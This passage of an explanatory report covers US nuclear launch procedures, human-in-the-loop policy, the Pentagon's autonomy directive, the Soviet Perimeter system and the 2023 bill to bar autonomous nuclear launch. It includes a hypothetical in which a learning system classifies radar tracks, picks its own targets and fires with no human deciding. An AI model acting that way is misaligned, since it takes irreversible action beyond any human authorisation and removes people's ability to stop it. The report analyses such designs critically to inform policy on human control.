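# Human Control of Nuclear Launch and the US Bill to Bar Autonomous Launch

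## How the United States decides to launch nuclear weapons

The United States holds nearly four thousand nuclear weapons, and one person, the president, can order their use. The Pentagon uses the term nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, for the sensors, command centers, communications links, written procedures and operators involved between the first sign of an attack and a launch. Machines already do much of this work, especially detecting and tracking missiles, while people make the decisions and turn the keys. US policy is to keep a person in every such decision. In 2023 legislators from both parties introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have written part of that policy into law, and in 2026 the Senate committee's draft of the annual defense authorization act included a categorical ban. How much a ban would change depends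 on which launch tasks people still do and which machines already do.

### Who may give the order

The president's power to order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent is called sole authority. It comes more from policy than from statute. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces its first codification to a 1948 National Security Council paper that left the decision to the president. The Pentagon reaffirmed the principle in a 2024 report to Congress. The usual legal basis is the president's constitutional role as commander in chief, and the Congressional Research Service states that neither the military nor Congress can overrule a launch order. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of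 command.

Officers must refuse an illegal order, such as one that breaks the laws of armed conflict, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* points out that they must carry out every legal one. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead to consultation and changes to the order more often than to refusal.

The political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes between the military waking the president and the president waking the military. In the second case, no missiles are in the air, and the officers who take the call have time to ask why. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM, the command responsible for nuclear operations), told Knight-Boyle that he would first have called his own operations center to find out what was going on. But the system's designers had the first case in mind, a surprise attack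 by the Soviet Union, when there is little time and automation looks most useful.

### From the first heat signature to the president

Infrared satellites detect a launch first. They scan the whole surface of the earth for the heat of large rocket engines and send their data to ground stations, which process it and pass it to STRATCOM in Omaha, the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon, and the joint US-Canadian North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado Springs. Five ground radars, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, then detect the missiles in mid-flight and estimate where they came from and where they will land. The United States uses both systems because infrared sensors and radars rely on different physics, so a fault in one is unlikely to show up in the other.

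Machines do most of the early-warning work. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the existing technology as semi-automated. It has blind spots that processing cannot remove. Knight-Boyle notes that the sensors cannot tell a nuclear warhead from a conventional one on the same type of missile, and that a glide vehicle can manoeuvre after leaving its rocket, so its target may not be clear until late.

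Early-warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM then make the first human judgment, deciding how confident they are that the attack is real, and report to their commanders. They also consider other intelligence and the political situation, so a warning during a crisis with Russia carries more weight than the same warning on a quiet day. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that confidence can be very high but that there is "almost no such thing as absolute certainty", and the false alarms of the Cold War support his point.

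If the warning survives that assessment, a telephone conference starts at lower levels and adds more senior people until someone decides that the president must join. In a massive surprise attack, the STRATCOM commander or the officer in charge of the Pentagon command center would probably skip the intermediate stages. The White House Military Office finds the president and connects the secure line, and aides move him to a bunker or an aircraft if they can. The STRATCOM commander would probably brief him on the options. The secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs may advise him if they can be reached and he wants to hear from them. Once the participants begin discussing nuclear strikes, the command center opens a formal "nuclear decision conference" to select, authenticate and pass on an order.

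Long before any crisis, the president sets or inherits written guidance on what nuclear forces should achieve if deterrence fails. The secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs turn that guidance into more detailed instructions. Military planners then pick targets and match weapons to them by yield, range and accuracy, and lawyers check the resulting options against the laws of armed conflict. The options go into the "black book", which travels with the president in a briefcase known as the football. Jimmy Carter complained that the book was too dense for a quick decision, and planners cut it down. A military aide to Bill Clinton later likened it to a "Denny's breakfast menu". The president may choose an option from the book, ask STRATCOM for a new one, or do nothing and wait.

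### The coded order and the crews

To order a launch, the president proves his identity with a code on a plastic card called the biscuit, which does not itself unlock any weapons. The Pentagon command center checks the code and turns his order into an encrypted Emergency Action Message. The message is about 150 characters long and contains the strike plan, the launch time, codes that authenticate the order, and codes that unlock the missiles and warheads. A crew has the launch keys in its own safe but cannot fire without an order, because the unlock codes arrive with it.

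A squadron of fifty land-based missiles has five launch crews of two officers each. Each crew takes a sealed card from its safe, compares the codes, enters the number of the strike plan so that the computer can aim the missiles (in peacetime they point at the open ocean), and unlocks them. Under the two-person rule, both officers then turn their keys together at the set time. Two of the five crews must turn their keys for the missiles to launch, so a single rogue crew cannot launch them, but the launch would still go ahead if the other three crews refused. On a submarine, four people take part: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile after launch.

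People make different judgments at each stage. Early-warning teams judge whether the attack is real, the president decides how to respond, and launch crews judge whether the order is genuine. The 150-character message the crews receive gives them no evidence about anything else. Replacing a launch crew with a relay would remove a protection against unauthorized use, but the president would still decide whether to launch. If a classifier replaced the early-warning team, every key and code would remain in place, but the president would rely on software to determine whether the attack was real.

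### The time budget

The table combines flight times from the Congressional Research Service with Knight-Boyle's figures for the last steps of a launch. The bottom row subtracts the time for those steps from the flight time. The result overstates the time left, because missiles launched from silos must be well clear before the attacking warheads arrive.

| | Long-range missile from Russia | Missile from a submarine near the US coast |
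|---|---|---|
| Flight time | about 30 minutes | about 15 minutes |
| Command center encodes and sends the order | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Land-based crews fire, at the fastest | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Left for every earlier step | about 27 minutes | about 12 minutes |

Ground radars may detect long-range missiles about ten minutes after launch. A president who waits for that detection has at most seventeen minutes left, and the conference, the move to a safe place, the briefing and the identity check all take up part of that time. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. In his memoirs, Ronald Reagan put it at six minutes.

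If the estimate of ten minutes for the president's decision is about right, the other steps take about twenty of the thirty minutes that a long-range missile is in flight. A submarine-launched missile is in flight for only fifteen minutes, so the president would have no time to decide unless those steps went much faster.

### Launch under attack

Those minutes matter only if the president wants to fire before the incoming missiles land, an option known as launch under attack. Supporters argue that missiles in silos, whose locations are fixed and known, may not survive to be used later, and neither may the command system that would give the order. They add that an attacker who expects retaliation before its warheads arrive has less reason to strike. Opponents argue that bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis and submarines at sea may well survive, so a president can absorb the attack,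 find out what happened and then respond. William Perry, a former secretary of defense, and Tom Collina argue that US policy nonetheless pushes the president towards launching on warning. Defenders of the option reply that a president is always free to wait, and that he and his advisers would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack.

Official policy keeps the option to launch under attack but plays down the need for it. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, a formal statement of nuclear policy under President Biden, says that US forces can withstand a first attack and that the country does not rely on launch under attack for a credible response. It also denies that the land-based missiles are on "hair trigger" alert, citing the layers of control over them. Even with these safeguards, the missiles can leave two minutes after the crews receive an order.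 The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Failures of Biden's Nuclear Posture Review* welcomes the statement that forces can ride out an attack, but objects that the posture as a whole could still leave the president with ten minutes to decide. This objection is strong because most of the time pressure comes from the option to launch under attack. Dropping that option would lengthen the president's deliberation more than any faster software could.

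### The human in the loop

Three phrases describe how much control a person keeps over an automatic system. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take an action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, it acts without anyone approving or supervising that action. (The Pentagon defines an "autonomous weapon system" by whether it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.) In the US launch sequence, people are in the loop at the assessment, the decision, the authentication and the turning of the keys, but no one needs to approve each transfer of data from satellite to ground station.

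The 2022 review made this a stated policy. It commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop, without exception, for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or to end the use of nuclear weapons. "Executing" covers the coded message and the crews, while "informing" covers everything that shapes what the president hears, including the warning, the assessment of it, and the briefing on options. The policy is therefore much broader than a rule that only forbids a computer to fire a missile.

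The sentence also does not define "critical" or specify what the person in the loop must be able to do. An officer who reads out a machine's confidence score is arguably in the loop, and so is one who examines the raw tracks and overrules the machine.

No later review has replaced the 2022 posture review, which the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) identifies as the last formal one. The Pentagon decided in 2026 to conduct a less formal "nuclear strategy review" instead. According to August press reports summarized by the association, Elbridge Colby, the under secretary leading the new review, wants less emphasis on destroying an enemy's nuclear forces and more options for regional nuclear war. Neither aim concerns human control. On 24 November, Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley were still asking Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a classified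 briefing on the review, according to Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration's tactical nuclear plans*.

The 2022 sentence appears to remain the latest formal statement of the policy, because the present administration has not repeated or withdrawn it in any known public text. The administration could do either in a new review without a vote in Congress.

### What officials want AI for

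Officials have said little in public about which NC3 tasks they would give to AI. The 2022 review lists "advanced decision support technology" among the ways to strengthen the next generation of NC3, alongside better warning and attack assessment, but gives no details. Admiral Richard Correll, who took over STRATCOM in December 2025, told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that AI and autonomous weapons were changing the character of war, The Washington Times (2026) reported. At STRATCOM's annual symposium that August, he mentioned NC3 modernization together with the integration of AI and autonomous systems, according to Salem in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*. He presented them as parallel efforts, so his remarks are weak evidence of a plan to put AI into the launch sequence.

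In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp judge that AI for nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" while the Pentagon concentrates on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The one current NC3 use they name is cybersecurity. That fits the modernization program, because Knight-Boyle expects the new network to be more exposed to hackers than the old one, which was largely safe because it had no connection to the internet.

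AI is more likely to affect a launch decision through early warning. Agahi suggests that AI could improve how the early-warning system processes, verifies and presents information. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, and Chris McGuire, formerly of the State Department, discuss whether better data and decision support would lower the risk of nuclear war or merely make escalation faster and harder to follow. All of these uses fall under "informing" in the 2022 sentence.

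Software could also speed up planning. STRATCOM can already build a new strike option during a crisis if it involves only a few weapons, and Kehler told Knight-Boyle that the command has worked for decades to cut the time this takes. Even if software drafted these options, lawyers and planners at STRATCOM, the Joint Staff and the office of the secretary of defense would still have to review each one before it reached the president.

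## Automated and autonomous launch systems

Software that drafts strike options for planners and lawyers to review leaves the launch decision with people. A machine launch would fire a nuclear weapon without a human decision on that particular launch. Writers often use "automated" and "autonomous" interchangeably for systems that could do this. Engineers distinguish the two terms by how a system arrives at its action, while the Pentagon goes by which steps the system carries out without a person. As a result, an engineer may call a device automated when the Pentagon classes it as autonomous.

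### Sorting by technique

An automated system follows rules set by its designers. A circuit that closes a switch when three sensors all read above a set level is automated, and so is a million-line program if its designers specified what it should do with each kind of input. An autonomous system, as engineers use the term, determines its own action in situations its designers did not spell out. A program trained on thousands of simulated attacks is autonomous in this sense because its response to a new pattern of radar tracks comes from its training rather than from a written rule.

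A fixed-rule system differs from a trained neural network (a program whose behavior depends on numerical settings adjusted during training) more in whether anyone can read its rule than in how predictable it is. Both give the same action whenever they receive the same inputs, provided that engineers have stopped training the network and haven't added randomness. A radar display with a thousand cells, each either on or off, has 2^1000 possible patterns, a number with 302 digits, so nobody can test them all. An engineer who reads the rule "fire if more than fifty cells are on" still knows what the system will do with every pattern, but can know a trained network's response only to patterns that somebody has tried.

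### Sorting by function: Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under its definition, a weapon system is autonomous if it can "select and engage targets" after activation with no more input from an operator. The definition does not mention AI, and *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports a defense official's remark that not all autonomous weapon systems would incorporate AI.

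An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets by itself, but it is designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon has malfunctioned. This arrangement is known as having a human "on the loop."

In a semi-autonomous weapon system, an operator selects the targets. The software may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the weapon to its target. The operator may select a single target or a particular group, such as one formation of enemy tanks. "All tanks of this model" is not a particular group, so a weapon that hunts for any tank of that model is autonomous.

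The 2012 version of the directive used the term "human operator" in passages that the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time. The 2023 version drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses almost the same test, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit* (2026).

These categories do not ban any weapons. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS before the 2023 reissue, pointed out that the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. The current text calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and three to approve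 them again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this when there is an urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming weapons.

### A crude device and a sophisticated adviser

A device wired to the early-warning network could identify the country from which a missile came, look that country up in a printed table and fire at the targets listed there. Every step would follow a fixed rule, and an engineer in the 1960s could have built it. Under the directive, it would be an autonomous weapon system because, once someone switched it on, it would select and engage targets without an operator.

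An AI model might take in satellite data, radar tracks and intelligence reports, conclude that an attack is under way and recommend a strike option to the president. This model would be far more technically advanced than the box, but it would not engage targets, and the president would still choose. The directive covers only weapon systems, so it probably would not apply to the model. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the software linking detection to a strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, the directive might cover the model, depending on how closely its output is connected to the launch.

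A system that fires at fixed targets is harder to classify. Suppose planners loaded the targets into the missiles years ago, and the system determines only whether and when to fire. The Pentagon could call this semi-autonomous because people selected the targets and the directive lists "timing of when to fire" among the functions that software may perform. Critics could respond that the planners are not obviously "operators", and that listing a target in a contingency plan is different from selecting it for an actual engagement. That objection seems closer to the directive's purpose, but the wording supports either reading.

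If the box is autonomous, it needs approval from the senior officials, because nuclear retaliation does not fit the exemptions for local defense. If it is semi-autonomous, it does not need that approval, although the separate policy of keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions would still apply. The definitions work well for homing missiles and drones, where the grave decision is which target to attack. In nuclear planning, staff choose targets long in advance, and the grave decision is whether to fire at all. The 2023 bill relies on the same idea of an autonomous weapon, so it has the same problem.

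### The revision due in 2026

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The January 2023 reissue kept its core. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which orders faster adoption of AI across the military and the intelligence agencies. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the memorandum gives the Pentagon ninety days to update the directive and requires annual reviews after that.

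The ninety days ran out on 3 September. No new version had appeared by the end of that month, according to a Washington Post report relayed in *Смерть от тысячи порезов*, from the Russian-language outlet RTVI. The 2023 definitions therefore appear to remain in force. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would manage the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* presents the update as a chance to tighten the definitions, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

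*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revision of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine that was approved in April 2026 without public announcement. The revised doctrine envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans initiate actions in current practice. It adds that future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine covers military targeting in general, and the report does not mention any change to nuclear launch procedures. The revision does show that the Pentagon is willing to plan for humans to supervise AI actions rather than approve them in other operations.

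### The Soviet Perimeter system

The best-known automated retaliation system is the Soviet Union's Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. It entered service in January 1985. Soviet leaders feared a decapitation strike, an attack that would kill them before they could order a response. The American Pershing II missiles that began arriving in West Germany in late 1983 added to this fear because they could reach Soviet territory within minutes.

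David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), a history of the end of the arms race, gives the fullest popular account of how the Soviet Perimeter system worked. The system lay dormant in peacetime, but the top leadership could give advance permission for its use in a crisis. Duty officers in a deep, globe-shaped bunker were to launch the command rockets if they confirmed three conditions: they had this permission, they had lost contact with the political and military leadership, and sensors had detected the light, ground shock and radiation of nuclear explosions.

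A command rocket was a converted ballistic missile with a radio transmitter in place of a warhead. It would fly over the country and broadcast the launch order to the nuclear forces that had survived, so the order did not depend on cables or ground antennas that an attack might have destroyed. In a test in November 1984, a command rocket sent the order to a heavy intercontinental missile at the Baikonur test site. The United States also had rockets with transmitters, the Emergency Rocket Communications System, from the 1960s until 1991. That system relayed an order that a person had given and had no network of blast sensors.

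Accounts differ on whether the system left the final launch decision to people. Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, drew wide attention to the system in October 1993 with a New York Times article, "Russia's Doomsday Machine". Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear communications, replied in the same newspaper a few months later with "The Doomsday Machine's Safety Catch". Other former Soviet officials and engineers had given interviews for *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon. Nicholas Thompson retold the story in Wired's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009).

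| Account | What happens at the last step |
|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin, former senior officer of the missile forces, interviewed in 1992 | Once activated in a crisis, the system launches automatically when sensors register light, radioactivity and pressure |
| Andrian Danilevich, former General Staff officer, interviewed in 1992 | The military explored automatic triggers but, as far as he knew, did not field them |
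| Viktor Surikov, missile designer, interviewed in 1993 | Designers proposed an automatic trigger, and the military leadership rejected it |
| Yarynich | A human crew keeps the last step |
| Hoffman | Duty officers launch the command rockets after checking three conditions |
| Thompson | The system checks the conditions, then passes launch authority to whoever is on duty in the bunker |

The evidence favors a human crew, but less strongly than the number of rows suggests, because Hoffman and Thompson both drew on Yarynich, so the last three accounts are not independent. This gives more weight to Danilevich and Surikov, who separately recalled that the fully automatic trigger never entered service. Korobushin may have been describing the design that his colleagues remembered as rejected. All of these men were speaking from memory about a secret system.

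It is also unclear how much judgment a crew could exercise. Officers sealed in a bunker and cut off from their leaders would know little beyond the sensor data. They could refuse to launch, which is a real safeguard, but they could not investigate whether the war had been a mistake or whether someone was negotiating an end to it.

Requiring several conditions at once greatly reduces the risk of a false trigger only if the conditions fail for different reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ground-shock sensors give a false report on one day in a thousand and that communications with the leadership fail on one day in a thousand. If the two failures are unrelated, they coincide on one day in a million, or about once in 2,700 years. If half of the events that cause false reports also cut communications, as a large earthquake might, the failures coincide on one day in 2,000, or about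 once every five and a half years. Light and radiation sensors help because an earthquake sets off neither. Requiring advance permission helps by limiting the risk of a false trigger to times of crisis, though communications are also more likely to fail in a crisis that has turned into a conventional war.

Russian officials say that Perimeter still exists. Sergei Karakaev, commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, told the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda in December 2011 that it was on combat duty and could pass a launch order to missiles that no other signal could reach. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, said in 2018 that the system was working and had even been improved. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, alluded to the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with Trump, mockingly adding that it did not exist. Karakaev's remark is the most useful of these because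 he commanded the force that would launch the missiles. It confirms that the command rockets exist but does not settle whether sensors can now trigger them without a crew.

### One warning, four designs

An invented example shows where the human decision falls in different systems. During a crisis, satellites report twenty missiles rising from a Russian missile field. Ten minutes into the flight, ground radars report twenty tracks heading for American silos, and two minutes later the secure line to the president fails. The attack is real in one version of the example, while in the other someone has accidentally loaded exercise data into the software that processes both satellite and radar reports, and the line has failed for an ordinary reason. Comparing the satellite and radar reports would not expose the error, because it enters after the sensors.

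**Advice to a human.** An AI model reports an attack with 98 percent confidence and recommends a strike option. The president, or a successor if the president is dead, decides. If the missiles take about three minutes to launch after the order, the decision must come before minute 27. No missiles launch until staff restore the line to the president or find someone else with authority, so a real attack may destroy the silos first. If the alarm is false, the delay gives officers time to find the exercise data. The main risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. A president who gets through at minute 20 may trust the 98 percent figure, although the model calculated it from the corrupted data.

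With a human veto over automatic release, the computer starts a countdown at minute 12 and fires at minute 20 unless a designated officer stops it. He has eight minutes to intervene and cannot supervise the missiles after launch. If he mistakes the exercise data for a real attack, freezes, or cannot reach the controls, the missiles launch. If he mistakes a real attack for a false alarm, he prevents the retaliation. The designers must also choose what happens when the system loses contact with him. If the countdown continues, a broken cable removes the only safeguard, but if it stops, an attacker can disable the system by cutting the cable.

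**A rule armed beforehand by a human.** Three days earlier, as the crisis worsened, the president switched on a system with a fixed rule: fire if satellites and radars both report at least ten missiles and the president has been out of contact for five minutes. Both conditions hold at minute 17, and the system launches its missiles. The president made his decision before there was any warning to assess. The exercise data satisfy the rule as well as a real attack would, but the system would not respond to a real attack with nine missiles or with low-flying cruise missiles that it does not track. It also stays armed after the crisis unless someone switches it off.

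**A release chosen by a learning system.** Engineers trained a model on simulated attacks and exercises because no country has ever suffered an attack by nuclear missiles, and commanders put it into service a year ago. At minute 10 it classifies the tracks as an attack, selects its own targets and fires. People chose the training data, set the objective and approved the deployment, but nobody chose this launch or its targets. The false data may resemble the model's simulated training examples more closely than a real attack would, which makes this fault especially bad for a learned system. The model is also prone to errors in situations that differ from its training, so it might not recognize a real attack that uses unfamiliar tactics. An enemy could also look for inputs that mislead it.

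| Design | Who decides | When | Typical error | Class under Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to a human | The president | After the warning, by minute 27 | Trusting bad advice, or deciding too late | Probably outside the directive |
| Human veto | The officer with the stop control | Between minutes 12 and 20 | Failing to stop a false launch, or stopping a justified one | Operator-supervised if the system selects targets, otherwise disputed |
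| Rule armed beforehand | The president who armed it | Three days earlier | A case that its authors did not foresee | Disputed if the targets are fixed, autonomous if the rule selects them |
| Learning system | Nobody decides on this launch | People last decided at deployment, a year earlier | Misreading a situation unlike its training | Autonomous |

A launch system's technique can vary independently of where a human decides. The engineers could put the learned model into the veto design, where an officer could still stop a launch, or replace the AI adviser with a simple formula and leave the president's role unchanged. The technique affects which errors a system is likely to make, while the placement of the human decision determines whether anyone who has seen the warning can still stop the launch. Arming a rule three days ahead is also a human decision, but the person who makes it knows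 nothing about the warning that later triggers the launch.

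## What the 2023 bill would prohibit

To keep a human decision in the launch sequence, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023 would bar federal spending on using an autonomous weapon to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a nuclear launch, unless people controlled five aspects of the weapon's use. The bar would clearly cover a learning system that picks its own targets and fires. Whether it would cover a system that fires at targets planners chose years ago depends on the meaning of "select", a word the bill takes from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

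### Sponsors and fate

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* in the House on 26 April 2023 as H.R. 2894. Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, joined him. Senator Markey introduced the Senate version, S. 1394, on 1 May with Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders. The House bill went to the Armed Services and Foreign Affairs committees, and the Senate bill went to Armed Services.

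Neither bill got out of committee. Referral to committee is the last action in ProPublica's record of the Senate bill and LegiScan's entry for the House bill. Both bills expired with the 118th Congress in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the act as defunct. The bill had bipartisan support only in the House, where the American Institute of Physics counted 20 Democrats and five Republicans among the cosponsors. For the Senate bill, ProPublica lists only Markey's three original cosponsors, none of them a Republican.

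The bill's sponsors described its purpose in different ways. Lieu promised human control over nuclear weapons "no matter what happens in the future" (Common Dreams, 2023). Markey wanted humans alone to "command, control, and launch" them, according to Government Executive's *Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Keep AI from Going Nuclear* (2023). In the same article, Buck accepted that military AI could be appropriate for national security but wanted human beings to have "the final say" over the most sensitive military decisions. Buck's description is the closest to the bill's text. Markey's is broader, because command and control includes early warning and communications, which the bill barely addresses.

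Council for a Livable World, an arms control group, endorsed the bill as a way to codify existing Pentagon policy. The bill would have codified only part of that policy, because the 2022 posture review also promises a human in the loop for actions that inform the president's decision.

The bill would not have restricted the president's own power to order a launch. A president who decided alone, even on a whim, would still have counted as a human in control. Markey and Lieu addressed the president's power in a separate bill, the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, which they reintroduced twelve days before the House AI bill. Senator Edward Markey's office (2023) said that act would prohibit a president from launching a first strike without authorization from Congress.

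### The findings and the sense of Congress

The bill has nine findings, which give Congress's reasons for legislating and are not binding on their own. One gives the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, and another lists the effects of a large nuclear war, from firestorms to agricultural failure. Three cite existing policy or official advice: the 2022 review, a State Department declaration of February 2023 with nearly the same human-control language, and a recommendation from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created. The commission wanted the United States to affirm that nobody but a person may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to ask Russia and China for matching promises. The bill does not require negotiations with anyone. It also replaces the commission's simple test of who authorizes the use with a more complicated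 test of what a weapon can do.

The other four findings concern the laws of war and the moral case for human judgment. One quotes a treaty ban on the indiscriminate "placement" of weapons, though the wording comes from a protocol on mines and booby traps. Another cites the Pentagon's law of war manual on commanders' responsibility to reduce harm to civilians. A third quotes Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, which argued that robots lack "compassion, empathy, mercy, and judgment", an objection that would apply even to a machine that never misread radar data.

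None of the nine findings mentions false alarms. John Tierney, the director of Council for a Livable World, nonetheless endorsed the bill because it would reduce the risk of a launch by mistake, which is probably an easier argument to make to a skeptical colleague than the moral one. The two arguments can also lead to different laws. A legislator persuaded by the moral argument would reject a machine even if it had a better record than people, but one worried about mistakes might accept it.

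The findings precede a "sense of Congress", a formal statement of opinion with no legal effect. Its first part claims that lethal autonomous nuclear weapons outside meaningful human control "cannot properly adhere to international humanitarian law". This is disputable because the legality of a strike depends heavily on its target and the expected harm to civilians, and a person can order an illegal strike too. Supporters can answer that a person has to weigh the military gain against that harm in the circumstances at the time. The second part says that artificial intelligence should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

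The draft on Markey's website has the same wording as the Senate bill, with blanks for the number, date and committee. The House and Senate texts differ slightly. The House version of the ninth finding describes human control as necessary to comply with humanitarian law, while the Senate version lists compliance, human control and human legal judgment separately as essential.

The Senate's first finding also mistakenly cites the directive by the date of its 2012 version, which the Pentagon had replaced three months earlier, but uses the 2023 wording. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that this wording had dropped "human" before "operator". The error would have had no practical effect, because the binding part of the bill does not rely on that date.

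### The funding bar

Section 4 contains the only binding rule. It forbids the government to obligate or expend money, in any fiscal year, on the use of an autonomous weapons system without meaningful human control for either of two purposes:

1. launching a nuclear weapon
2. selecting or engaging targets for the purposes of launching one

Obligating money means committing the government to pay it, for instance by signing a contract, and expending it means paying it out. The ban would cover every federal agency, including the Department of Energy, which builds the warheads. It would be permanent, whereas many spending restrictions last one year unless renewed.

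The bill restricts spending instead of forbidding machine launch outright, and it gives no reason for this choice. The reason is probably constitutional: no money may leave the Treasury without an appropriation by Congress, so Congress has clearer authority to restrict spending than to tell the commander in chief how to fight. Spending restrictions are also routine in defense legislation, which makes it easier to attach one to a larger bill.

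The bill bars spending money "to use" a system, and does not mention research, design, construction, testing or installation. A contractor could argue that building an automatic launch system is not using one. The word "deploy" appears in the heading of section 4 and would plausibly cover installing a system and putting it on alert, but a heading carries less weight than the text beneath it. If "use" is read narrowly, the Pentagon could build and test the whole system and break the law only when it switched the system on, or perhaps only when the system fired. By then, almost all the money would have been spent. A bar on money to "develop, test, deploy or use" such a system would have avoided this problem, but it would also have stopped research into how these systems fail.

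The term "artificial intelligence" appears in the bill's title and in the sense of Congress but not in the funding bar. The omission is sensible because Congress did not have to define AI, and the bar would treat a fixed-rule device from the 1960s the same as a neural network if both selected and engaged targets. But it also means that an advanced AI model can play a large part in a launch decision without falling under the bar. MeriTalk (2023) reported that the bill would keep AI from "having a role in making nuclear launch decisions", but section 4 would do much less. MeriTalk also described the bar as covering an "automated system", but the bill's term is "autonomous weapons system", and a fixed-rule system counts only if it meets that definition.

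The bill has no waiver, so neither the president nor the defense secretary could suspend the ban in an emergency. This makes it stricter than the directive, which lets the deputy secretary waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon. But the bill creates no penalty and requires no report to Congress, so lawmakers would have to learn about a secret system through their ordinary oversight of classified programs.

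### Why the bill freezes the Pentagon's definition

The bill takes its definition of an autonomous weapons system from Directive 3000.09 "as in effect on the date of the enactment of this Act". Without that phrase, the Pentagon could narrow the law by rewriting its own directive, with no vote in Congress. It might, for example, exclude any system that a commander had armed in advance.

This is a realistic worry. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders annual reviews of the directive to keep up with "rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". NDTV reported that the Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. If Congress had passed the bill in 2023, neither the reviews nor the revision could have altered the definition in the statute. But the protection starts only at enactment, so if Congress passed the same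 text after the Pentagon had issued a weaker directive, it would freeze the weaker definition.

Freezing a definition also has drawbacks. Pentagon lawyers might have to apply the old definition to nuclear systems and a new one to everything else, and the old one might be a poor fit for later technology.

The freeze also has a gap, because the directive does not itself define "weapon system". The Department of Defense refers readers to the "current edition" of its dictionary of military terms. That dictionary has traditionally counted a weapon's related equipment and personnel as part of the system, which would help bring launch computers under the bill. If the Pentagon later narrowed the entry, its lawyers could argue that the narrower meaning applied. Their opponents could reply that the bill froze the directive together with everything it referred to on that day. The second reading fits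 the bill's purpose better, but the bill lacks a sentence that would settle the matter.

### Meaningful human control

The bill defines meaningful human control as human control of "the selection and engagement of targets" and of "the time, location, and manner of use". The definition joins these five elements with "and", so a system that lacks human control of any one of them is not under meaningful human control, and the bar applies to it.

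Each of the five elements is either under human control or not, which gives 2^5 = 32 combinations. With "and" joining the elements, only one combination satisfies the definition. With "or", 31 would, including one in which a person chose only the location and the system decided everything else.

At first sight, no weapon could meet both definitions. If a weapon selects and engages targets by itself, it is hard to see how a person could control either step. If nobody could, every autonomous weapon would lack meaningful human control, and the words "not subject to meaningful human control" would add nothing to the bill.

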